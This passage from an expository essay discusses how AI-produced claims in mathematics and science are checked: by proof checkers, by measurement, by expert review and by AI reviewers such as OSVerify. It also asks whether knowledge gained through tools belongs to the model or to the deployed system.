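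A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a theorem, but it can't check some other claims about mathematics, such as who had an idea first. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model, all with Lean proofs. The company also claimed in its announcement that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Mathematicians noticed the missing credit because they knew the literature.

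### Measurement and experiment

A valid calculation can give the wrong answer about the physical world. If someone uses the Moon's gravity to calculate when a stone dropped on Earth will land, every later step may be correct, and a mechanical check of the derivation alone would find no error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers that checks starting equations separately for this reason. That check relies on what is already known about the equations, so someone may have to make a measurement to test a new physical claim.

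A measurement is a useful check on a claim when the result could have been different if the claim were false. A camera doesn't necessarily give a model such a check. A model might correctly read "3.2 mg" from a photograph of an instrument's display, but the photograph can't show whether the staff calibrated the instrument. Reynolds therefore expects image input to help more with recognising objects than with tasks that need accurate measurement.

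Experiments also need interpretation, and automating that interpretation can introduce errors. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it set out to make. Software proposed the recipes and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the patterns and argued in 2024 that the software had often misidentified the products and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The robots had performed real experiments, but the two groups disagreed over whether the system's analysis could detect a failure.

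### Human review

When no automatic checker covers a claim, people usually ask an expert. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that only two held up under expert review. OpenAI tried an internal model on the problems and at one point thought at least six of its solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

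Experts can check an output only if they have time to read it and can understand it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, though that wouldn't have shown that the proof was wrong. Length is also a problem. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, an important theory in physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until it is released.

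AI reviewers may reduce the work of checking outputs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on important problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. The OpenAI reviewers may have missed these errors because they tend to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. But OSVerify also uses leading AI models, so its different procedure may matter more than where its models come from. These individual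 cases don't show how often OSVerify misses an error in a proof or reports an error in a correct one.

### Whether the model knows or only the system does

Two copies of a model can have identical weights and differ only in whether they have a search tool. If the Australian parliament moved to Melbourne tonight, only the copy with the tool could name the new capital tomorrow. Since the weights are the same, it is natural to credit the difference to the deployed system, as Reynolds does. Reynolds adds that the system need not have a mind.

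People rely on outside sources too, though. Someone who looks up Australia's capital in an atlas then knows it, and we don't say that only the person and the atlas together know it. If a model can have beliefs at all, one that reads a reliable page and bases its answer on it could also know that answer. The model also contributes when it starts a search or detects that two pages disagree. But the person will probably remember the capital tomorrow, while the model will usually have lost the information unless the system has stored it.

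The case for crediting the model with knowledge is weaker when the check happens after it has answered. Suppose a separate program compares each dose the model gives with a reference table and blocks the wrong ones, without sending anything back to the model. The pharmacist then receives more reliable answers, but the model is unchanged. If she looks up the doses herself instead, the whole system may be just as reliable, and the simplest description is that she knows the dose.
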